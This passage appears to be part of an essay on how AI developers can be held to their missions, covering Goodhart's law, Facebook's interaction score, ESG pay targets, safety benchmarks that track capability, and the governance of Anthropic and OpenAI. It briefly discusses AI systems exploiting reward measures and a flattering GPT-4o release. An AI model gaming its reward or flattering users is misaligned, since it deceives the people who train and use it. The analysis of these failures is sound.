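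Process checks answer part of the argument about drift, because they give managers some feedback on the mission while a decision is still open. But Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI's testers raised doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release, and managers launched it anyway. A developer could make such warnings harder to override by publishing, before an assessment begins, which findings would stop a launch.

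## What goes wrong when a mission measure becomes a target?

If a developer publishes which test findings would stop a launch, its staff have reason both to make the model safer and to look for a way past the test. Goodhart's law is about this kind of pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that a measure can undergo under it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial kind requires somebody to exploit the measure.

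### Four ways a measure can fail

Regressional failure affects every imperfect measure. Suppose a foundation scores thousands of projects on how much they would benefit humanity. True benefit has a variance of 1 across the projects, and the error in the scores has a variance of 3. (Variance describes how widely values spread around their average.) If both follow a bell curve and are unrelated, the scores have a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, and on average a quarter of a project's lead in the scores reflects true benefit. A project that scores 4 points above average will therefore deliver, on average, 1 point of extra benefit, and the other 3 points come from error.

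That project is still a better choice than one that scores 2, which would deliver half a point. The foundation would make a mistake only if it expected 4 points and paid accordingly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because anyone who knows how large the errors are can correct for them. Few developers could make that correction when measuring benefit to humanity, since they would first need to know the true benefit of at least some projects.

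An extremal failure occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. Pupils who spend 40 minutes a day with an AI tutor may learn more than those who spend 20. But if a company maximises time with the tutor, pupils could end up using it for six hours a day and no longer sleeping properly. *Embedded Agency* describes such failures as harder to anticipate than ordinary error because the change can be sudden.

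In a causal failure, a company raises the measure without affecting the outcome it is meant to track. Countries with more chatbot users may have higher incomes, but perhaps only because richer people buy more technology. If so, giving away subscriptions would raise the number of users but barely change incomes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version of this in AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, the model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

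In an adversarial failure, someone with different aims exploits the measure. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a British reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. If a developer paid clinics for every patient its medical software helped, the clinics might run it on healthy people. AI systems can also exploit measures. Gao and colleagues thought that the models they studied were too weak to do this deliberately but that later models might.

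A flawed measure can merely disappoint or do harm, depending heavily on its largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the problem is mild when errors follow a bell curve. But if huge errors are much more common than huge benefits, higher scores can correlate with less benefit among the top scorers.

Suppose the foundation picks the top scorer out of 10,000 projects. With the errors described above, that project would deliver about 1.9 points of extra benefit. But if a trick unrelated to one project's merits raises its score by 50 points, that project will come top and, on average, deliver no extra benefit. If the trick does damage, the foundation will pick a harmful project. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the mathematics to cases like this, where the error and the true benefit are related.

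### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Research had suggested that such interaction was better for people's well-being than passively watching videos, and Zuckerberg said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The company measured success with a score for "meaningful social interactions" and ranked the posts in each user's News Feed to raise that score.

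Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less public motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The score therefore had to serve both the mission and the business.

Facebook built the first version in just over a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving them. The weights for early 2018 were as follows.

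| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had about five words or more. Facebook halved the points if the two people only belonged to the same group, and multiplied them by 0.3 if they were strangers. Under these rules, a holiday photo with 50 likes from friends earned about 50 points. A political post on which ten strangers each left an angry emoji (5 points) and an insulting sentence (30 points) earned 10 × (5 + 30) × 0.3 = 105 points.

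The score did not distinguish conversations from quarrels, and Facebook's own researchers soon noticed. In the summer of 2018 many users told the researchers that their feeds had got worse. A memo that November found that links to BuzzFeed and other publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. Its author wrote that the incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission". In April 2019 researchers reported one Polish political party's estimate that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Nieman Lab (2021) also mentions an outside analysis from 2019 that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

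Facebook's staff proposed several repairs, including no longer favouring posts that the algorithm expected to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss on the interaction score. A score meant to represent healthier contact between people had become a reason to reject a change meant to promote it. This resembles surrogation, although Zuckerberg may simply have wanted people to use Facebook more.

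The clearest evidence comes from Facebook's angry emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook had already cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In 2020 it cut the weight to one and a half, and that September it cut the angry reaction to zero. The company had put off this last change for more than a year, but once it was made, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

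Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which people had been posting to push content up the feed. The ranking system also failed at extreme scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. When Facebook halved the score of one of these because it seemed harmful, the post still ranked first.

Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. Reason (2021) argued that the news organisations criticising Facebook chase provocative content too. Users also chose "love" about 26 times as often as "angry", and the two reactions had the same weight for most of this period, so anger was a small part of the total. The political parties had an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks. The score also did some good by showing people more posts from close friends, which they found more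 meaningful.

But the score's design would have been a problem even if no one had cheated. Facebook wanted to measure the quality of people's relationships and had data on their clicks, so it based the score on clicks. Daily users rose when Facebook tested the score, which gave the company a commercial reason to keep it after its researchers had found the flaws.

### Small loans and poor borrowers

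Average loan size is the usual measure of whether a lender serves the poor, but CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* accepts it only as a very rough guide to poverty, because a client's first few loans mostly reflect how much the lender is willing to risk. *Seven Aspects of Loan Size* (2001) points out that "size" has several meanings, including the amount paid out, the average balance and the size of each instalment.

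Researchers can work around these faults by adding other measures, as Mersland and Strøm did. But suppose a donor paid lenders to keep their average loan small. A lender could replace one $400 loan with four $100 loans to the same woman on the same day, cutting its average by three-quarters without reaching anyone poorer. It could also refuse larger loans to clients who had shown they could repay them. A reward for small loans would have penalised Compartamos for lending its clients the larger sums they wanted.

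### Targets that companies choose for themselves

A company that sets its own target can make it easy or vague before anyone starts measuring. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined how 97 of the largest American companies paid their chief executives in 2020. Just over half used at least one environmental, social or governance (ESG) goal in setting that pay. The goals were narrow, and most concerned employees, typically diversity, inclusion or accidents. No company rewarded its chief executive for raising wages or making jobs more secure.

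Bebchuk and Tallarita then asked whether an outsider could judge these goals. An outsider needs a clear target, a published result and enough context to know whether the target was hard to reach. For example, a company that announces its board now has equal numbers of men and women may have appointed five women or merely lost one man.

Nine companies published both a target and a result for at least some goals. Only the electricity company Exelon also gave enough context to judge the results. It rewarded its chief executive for shorter and less frequent power cuts, and published figures for the two previous years and a comparison with similar companies. The length and frequency of power cuts are close to the ordinary operating measures of an electricity business, which is probably why Exelon could report them so well.

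The rewards were also small. Companies that disclosed the weight of these goals mostly set it at 1.5 to 3 percent of total pay, or about $315,000 to $630,000 for a chief executive earning the median $21 million. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the goals probably benefit executives more than anyone else, since a board can use a vague goal to justify a bonus whatever happens.

Bebchuk and Tallarita examined whether outsiders could check the goals, but not whether the goals changed anything. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford research summary, cites a 2023 finding by Cohen and colleagues that companies which tied pay to climate goals later reduced their emissions, though companies that already planned to cut emissions may have been the most willing to adopt such goals. A reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita in ProMarket argues that imprecise social goals can still work if the company also weakens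 its financial incentives, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies. Tying pay to environmental and social goals has spread regardless, and *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) reports that 75 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, do so.

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond pays more interest if it misses its target. In 2021 the food company General Mills borrowed $500 million at 2.25 percent a year and promised to cut certain greenhouse gas emissions by 21 percent between 2020 and 2025. If it failed, the rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point, or $1.25 million a year. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) calculates that this penalty and one on a similar loan would together have added about 0.5 percent to the company's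 interest bill. The choice of starting year also affects how hard the target looks. Emissions rose in 2020, so the promised cut was 17 percent from 2019 levels but 33 percent from 2018 levels.

Feldhütter and colleagues estimated from companies' past figures that the average chance of missing a target was between 14 and 39 percent. Even the higher estimate assumes only that companies continue as before, so most could expect to meet their targets without new effort. At those odds, some companies would miss even if most targets were easy. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* (2025) nevertheless argues that the first major round of misses disproves the view that targets are easy. The Italian energy company Enel, for instance, missed its emissions targets and incurred about €25 million in extra interest.

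Easy targets may still do some good. In *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) found that companies cut their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) about seven percentage points a year faster after issuing such bonds than companies that issued none. The issuers may already have been planning the cuts, though. Intensity can also fall because a company produces more, even if its emissions don't fall. Capital Monitor reports that this happened at Suzano, a Brazilian paper company, in 2020.

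Berrada and colleagues also found that investors overpaid for 36 percent of the bonds when they first went on sale. These bonds sold for more than they would have been worth if the company were certain to pay the penalty, so the company gained even if it missed its target. Feldhütter and colleagues, who used later market prices and a smaller set of bonds, found no such mispricing.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

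A mission measure may also improve through work the company would have done anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. It combined twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely scores on the safety benchmarks correlated with it.

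Researchers measured "alignment" with two benchmarks that reward answers people prefer. Scores on these benchmarks had correlations of 79 and 62 percent with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 68 percent with each other, so the alignment benchmarks measured capability about as well as tests designed to measure it. A developer could have raised its alignment score by training a larger model and then described the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

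These results are from models far weaker than today's, and the correlations may have changed. The two benchmarks also mainly reward helpfulness, so their correlations are weak evidence about tests of whether a model hides its intentions. But researchers can apply the same check to newer measures, and Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark. A low correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark measures safety, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

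### Making a measure harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reviews ways to protect a measure. The evidence for them is mostly arguments and examples, not trials, and each has a drawback.

Using several measures has the best experimental support. Choi and colleagues found that managers were less likely to mistake a measure for the goal when their pay depended on more than one measure. Manheim adds that if a school counts only reading and arithmetic, it gives science and art a weight of zero, so even a crude measure of the missing subjects can help. But the measures should not all share the same weakness. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop them cheating in tests, and Facebook's score combined many signals, but nearly all of them counted activity.

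Hiding a measure makes it harder to game, but the secret seldom lasts. Facebook does not publish the weights its algorithm uses, yet publishers and political parties worked out what it rewarded by watching which posts did well. Choosing the measure at random may work better. If a developer prepares its model for 10 tests from a set of 50, and an assessor draws 10 at random after training is finished, on average only two will be tests the developer prepared for. An outsider has to make the choice, because managers who made it themselves would know the measure. Manheim warns that staff may consider hidden or random measures unfair, and that people who don't understand the goal can't work toward a measure they never see.

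Outside auditors can confirm a result more easily than they can judge whether a target is ambitious. In a sample of sustainability-linked bonds that the law firm CMS analysed, external reviewers rated more than three-quarters of the targets "ambitious" or "very ambitious", which is hard to reconcile with Feldhütter and colleagues' estimates. The reviews were still useful, because the one for General Mills included past emissions, which let outsiders assess the target themselves. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise do more good by releasing the figures behind a safety target than by grading it.

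Human judgement can catch what a number leaves out. In Fehr and Schmidt's experiment, employers who relied on judgement earned far more than those who paid for the measurable task. But the people judging need some power over the decision. A Facebook employee suspected early on that favouring emotional reactions would encourage spam and abuse, and OpenAI's testers distrusted the flattering version of GPT-4o, but in both cases the company went ahead. Judgement can also be corrupt. Bebchuk and Tallarita object to vague pay goals because such goals leave the decision to directors whom the chief executive can influence. The person judging should therefore not depend on the person judged, which is difficult to arrange inside a company.

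A company can also use a measure as a floor, a minimum that a project must reach but gains nothing by exceeding. This protects the company against a bad measure, but it gives up much of what a good measure could achieve. In the foundation example, choosing the top scorer out of 10,000 projects yields 1.9 points of extra benefit if the errors are ordinary, and nothing if one project has found a trick. If the foundation instead rejects every project with a below-average score and picks one of the rest at random, it can expect about 0.4 points in either case.

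Minimum standards can turn into targets as well. Manheim cites the legal limit on how many hours an airline crew may work, which airlines came to treat as the number of hours to schedule. A developer whose model must catch 95 percent of dangerous requests may likewise stop improving it once it does.

### When a flawed measure is better than none

A company that rejects a flawed mission measure still has its sales figures, so it is choosing between commercial measures alone and both kinds together. Suppose revenue has a correlation of 0.3 with benefit to humanity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The foundation's score, which contains three times as much error as truth, has a correlation of 0.5. For each way of ranking projects, the table shows the extra benefit to expect from a project that ranks above about 98 percent of the others.

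| Basis for choosing | Expected extra benefit |
|---|---|
| Revenue alone | 0.60 |
| Mission score alone | 1.00 |
| Best combination, if their errors are unrelated | 1.10 |
| Revenue and a mission score that nearly duplicates it | 0.62 |

Adding even this very inaccurate score to revenue nearly doubles the benefit. In the last row, the mission score is as closely related to benefit as revenue is, but its correlation with revenue is 0.9, so it adds almost nothing. Safety benchmarks that mostly track capability have the same problem. A mission measure can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, as long as its errors differ from those of the commercial measure.

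This calculation covers only a choice between existing projects. Once people work to raise the score, the easiest way to raise it matters more than its accuracy. Splitting a loan into four creates some needless paperwork, but provoking an argument among strangers harms the people who take part. A flawed measure is worse than none if the easiest way to raise the score does damage that commercial pressure would not have done anyway. It can also be worse if managers use a good score to dismiss a warning they would otherwise have had to answer.

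A rough test for flattery would probably have been better than none when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, because the test's errors would have differed from those of the A/B tests. If OpenAI had used it only to set a minimum score for launch, a failing score could have delayed the release, but nobody would have earned a bonus for a higher one. The easiest way to cheat would have been to train the model to disagree with everybody, which users would have noticed within a day.

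## Who can hold a company to a broad mission in law?

A minimum score for flattery would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if somebody could have made OpenAI respect it. A mission is likewise enforceable only if an outsider can show that the company broke its promise and then obtain a remedy. Shareholders, the bodies that appoint directors, and state attorneys general all have some power to try, but their powers differ considerably between Anthropic and OpenAI.

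### What Delaware asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to name at least one "specific" public benefit in its charter, but it defines public benefit broadly, as any positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders' own. Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity" evidently meets the requirement.

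Directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' returns and the interests of those the company affects. A court will uphold their decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose a board is choosing between releasing a model now and testing it for two more months. The directors read the test results, question the safety team for an afternoon and vote to release. To win in court, a shareholder who thinks the release endangers humanity has to show that no sensible person could have agreed with the directors, not just that they were wrong. But a sensible person might well believe that humanity gains from having the model sooner. The same legal standard would have protected the board if it had voted to wait, lost $2 billion in sales and been sued by a shareholder over the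 loss.

Directors also owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit. Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue over the harm, as Adam Raine's parents did, but not over the company's failure to serve its mission. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith, and failing to balance the required interests normally counts as neither. A shareholder who won might therefore get a court order but no money from the directors.

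### Reporting on the mission

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement containing:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- facts, based on those standards, about how far the company met the objectives
- an assessment of its success

This is close to what critics of vague missions want, except that the board both sets the standards and judges whether the company has met them. An AI developer could adopt the objective of widening access to AI, choose weekly users as its standard, and report excellent results. Every figure in the statement could be accurate, but the company would still be using a commercial metric to measure its mission.

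The company doesn't have to publish the statement. *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion piece in Basis Point Insight, objects that companies can therefore neglect their obligations "behind closed doors". This objection is weaker for a company with publicly traded shares, since anyone can buy a share and receive the statement. The PBC rules also contain no penalty for sending a poor statement or failing to send one.

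Many other American states, including California, have followed a model law under which a benefit corporation must pursue a general benefit to society and the environment. This purpose is even broader than most Delaware purposes, but the company must assess its performance against a standard developed by an independent organisation and publish the assessment every year. Delaware lets the board choose the standard and allows, but doesn't require, the use of an outside one.

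An outside standard makes it harder for a board to count growth as a benefit. The company still chooses the standard. One designed for ordinary businesses would probably cover wages, suppliers and pollution, but not whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Reporting rules also need somebody to enforce them. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than a tenth of the benefit corporations examined had complied with their state's reporting requirement. The laws were new and many of the companies were small, so the figure is a poor guide to how a company the size of Anthropic would behave. But it does suggest that companies can easily ignore a duty to report when nobody checks whether they have done so.

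In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon reviewed the charters of the most economically important public benefit corporations. They found most of the stated purposes too vague and aspirational to have legal force, or even to serve as a reliable check on what the companies did. They also found that, apart from the stated purpose, the form gives shareholders much the same control as they have in an ordinary corporation.

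A vague purpose matters less if a public official can enforce it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, while Delaware's cannot. The purpose that Elon Musk's company xAI registered in Nevada was to advance scientific discovery and "deepen understanding of the universe". An official would find it hard to prove that the company had drifted from that purpose.

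### The price of a lawsuit

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Those suing must together hold at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent.

Anthropic's stock market listing therefore made a large difference. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares in November 2026 for about $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so two percent would be $30 billion. Since the listing, however, a group of shareholders has needed only $2 million in stock, or about 24,100 shares at the sale price. A pension fund or a few wealthy critics could afford that.

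OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027. When it restructured, a 2 percent stake was worth roughly $10 billion. The Foundation, which received 26 percent, easily qualifies to sue, but it has little reason to sue directors it can dismiss.

A shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but normally only if they owned shares when the board made the decision they are challenging. A campaigner therefore can't buy shares after a reckless launch and then sue over it. Shareholders who do qualify have a financial reason not to sue if the launch raised the share price.

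### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic described its "novel" governance structure in its registration statement of October 2026. It divides money and power among five kinds of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9 percent of the general vote, in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
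| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Public investors therefore have almost no say, and Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

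Large investors have no more say. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD. Most of the seven already supply it with chips or computing power. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as deciding when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, but adds that this is no evidence they have used those rights to pressure the company. The superstakeholder theory is therefore about as well supported as before.

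The founders are well protected from investors who might want more profit and less caution. They keep their 50.1 percent of the vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues or how many of their own they give away. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Their special share disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the sale price. Even after giving away four-fifths of that, as they have pledged, each would have about $4 billion that depends on Anthropic's commercial success.

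The trust is the part of the structure meant to protect the mission, and its trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

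Anthropic's trustees choose directors but have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the company's filing as reported by Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. A trustee who thought a new model was dangerous could advise the company against releasing it, or help to replace directors who supported the release, but could not stop it. The directors might not be able to stop it either. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a question. Frazier calls the selection of the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

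### How to overrule the trust

The trust's majority of four out of seven board seats is also less secure than it looks, because one of the four is a "designated" seat. If the trust elects someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

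The founders elect three directors. If the director in the designated seat sided with those three, they would have a majority, and the trust could not replace that director over a policy disagreement unless the committee or the employees agreed. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires the members of such a committee to be independent directors, but exempts companies that are under someone's control. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, so that power helped put a founder on a committee that can resist the trust.

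Mowshowitz probably had this route in mind when he concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might well take the trust's side, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But many also own shares, and OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision in 2023.

The trust has not always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so shareholders had chosen as many directors as it had. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

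Shareholders may have another way to overrule the trust. When Anthropic set it up, a large enough majority of shareholders could override the trustees, and the required majority was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, describes this as a safeguard for investors. But loops found no such override in the charter that applied just before the share sale and presumes it is in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published. If the override survives and votes are counted in the ordinary way, investors can no longer use it unless the founders join them. Outsiders can't check whether either condition holds, which makes the trust hard to rely on as a safeguard for humanity, however good the trustees are.

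### OpenAI and charity law

Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, only Anthropic's shareholders have the right to enforce its mission. OpenAI is different because it began as a charity. Its 2015 charter, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, said it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to research on safe AI.

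A charity has no shareholder or customer who can easily sue on the public's behalf, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so both states' attorneys general had authority over it. Delaware's attorney general can't sue an ordinary public benefit corporation for drifting from its mission, but can act if a charity misuses its assets. This power over charities let both officials set conditions when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025.

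In its memorandum with California, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit, the Foundation, could appoint and remove every director of the for-profit company. The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures. Stokel-Walker reports that it can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On paper, these powers go well beyond those of Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors and can't halt a release.

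The problem is that nearly all of the Foundation's directors, who hold these powers, also sit on the company's board. If the company launched a model recklessly, most of the people with the power to dismiss its directors would have to dismiss themselves. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, though Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without a vote. Within the company, Altman or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene against management rather than withhold its approval.

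Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she says that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a motive that Anthropic's trustees lack, because its stake in OpenAI pays for its charitable work. A director could sincerely believe that a launch that raised OpenAI's value would help cure diseases.

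The memorandum gives California's attorney general more definite terms to enforce than a promise to benefit humanity. Anyone can check who has the power to appoint OpenAI's directors, but it is much harder to check whether the safety committee considered halting a launch and decided against it for good reasons. Aprill notes that companies have to disclose so little that outsiders can't easily tell how well they are governed. An attorney general can demand documents, but first needs a reason to ask, and has many other charities to supervise.

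### *Musk v. Altman*

In 2024 Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, tried to enforce its mission by suing Altman and OpenAI. He alleged that they had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had donated. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and former directors testified that Altman had misled them. On 18 May the jury found against Musk because he had sued too late.

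The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Neither OpenAI, citing the verdict, nor its critics, citing the testimony, can fairly claim that the court decided that question in their favor. Musk also runs a rival AI company, so even a judgment for him would have been an odd model for enforcing the public interest.

Time limits on lawsuits are particularly hard to apply to mission drift because it happens gradually. OpenAI, for example, turned commercial in steps between 2019 and 2025. It would have answered a lawsuit in 2019 by saying that the nonprofit was still in charge and that investors' returns were capped. But if a plaintiff waits until the change is obvious, the time limit may have run out on the step that mattered. A mission with no date or threshold makes this worse, because nobody can identify the day the company broke it.

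### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

A company can also entrust its mission to independent directors who don't answer to investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn against this in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The title refers to the ice cream maker that the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*).

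For two decades any disagreements stayed private. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension fund investments in Unilever. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had wanted to prevent. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company.

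Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. The directors put the investors' money at risk, lost the fight and left the company with fewer people who shared their worries about safety. Discussing Anthropic's arrangement in June 2026, Fried considered it better because a large majority of the company's investors could abolish the trust. He calls this power a "kill switch" and expects that trustees who know about it "can't go too far".

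That is a sensible way to protect investors, but it is only partly about protecting the mission. Trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object can prevail only on the issues that matter least to investors. Fried would reply that guardians who push further lose everything, as they did at Ben & Jerry's. The share sale also gave the founders a majority of the general vote, so they may have replaced outside investors as the people the trustees must avoid offending.

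Three companies are very few to generalise from, and Anthropic's guardians have not yet had a public dispute. The six-month fall in Unilever's shares could have had several causes. The threat of a public quarrel may also have helped the independent board change Unilever's plans in the twenty years before the dispute, but nobody counts such cases.

Ben & Jerry's social mission was also broad, which helps explain why the dispute was so bitter. Unilever and the board could both claim to be acting within their rights because their agreement did not list the political questions the board could decide. If the agreement had specified in 2000 where the company would and would not sell, Unilever could have declined the purchase or gone ahead knowing the restrictions.

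### Permission to give up profit

So far the public benefit corporation looks like a weak promise, but its defenders value it because it lets directors put the mission first. According to TIME, Anthropic's legal form gives its board "legal room" to pursue a mission other than profit. Investors who lose money because Anthropic's directors delay a model knew when they bought their shares that the law required the board to weigh other people's interests against theirs.

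In the multitask model, this legal form removes a possible punishment for acting on the mission but does not raise a manager's commitment to it. It matters a good deal, but only to directors who are already committed and afraid of being sued. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the kind of decision the form protects, although the published accounts don't show that its directors would have decided differently without it.

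The permission may add less than it seems, because directors of ordinary corporations already have wide discretion. Hart and Zingales think many directors mistakenly believe they must maximise shareholders' returns, but that belief can still decide how they vote. A nervous board is more likely to turn down a profitable contract if the company's lawyers can point to a statute that plainly allows it.

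Legal permission to forgo profit also works best when investors can't remove the directors who use it. Anthropic's founders have both that permission and enough votes to keep their positions if investors object. Few executives are freer to put a mission first. For the same reason, hardly anyone could make them do so if they changed their minds, or if they came to believe that the profitable choice is also the right one, as Lévesque suspects companies under financial pressure will.

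A developer that wanted to do more than permit its directors to pursue a mission would not need a new law. Delaware already lets a public benefit corporation commit in its charter to report on its public benefit every year, publish the report and use an outside body's standard. The charter can also provide that a failure to balance the required interests counts as disloyalty or bad faith, which would expose directors to damages and give them a personal reason to ask what the charter's stated purpose requires.

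## How specific should a mission be?

Directors who risk paying damages for neglecting a mission will want to know exactly what it requires of them. A precise mission would make that clear, but it would also make them easier to sue. And because no company can foresee every choice it will face, one with too exact a mission may have to choose between breaking its promise and doing harm.

### Rules and standards

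Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone drives, whereas a court decides afterwards what a standard required. A speed limit that varied with weather and traffic would be complicated, but it would still be a rule if lawmakers had decided in advance how it varied.

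A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to study the question first, but it costs less to apply, because drivers, lawyers and courts don't have to work out what it means each time. Rules are therefore cheaper for decisions that come up often. Suppose an AI developer could either spend $1 million working out a rule about flattery and $10,000 checking each model against it, or spend $100,000 drafting a general ban on harmful flattery and another $100,000 on an inquiry into each model. The two approaches would cost the same after ten models, and the rule would be cheaper from then on.

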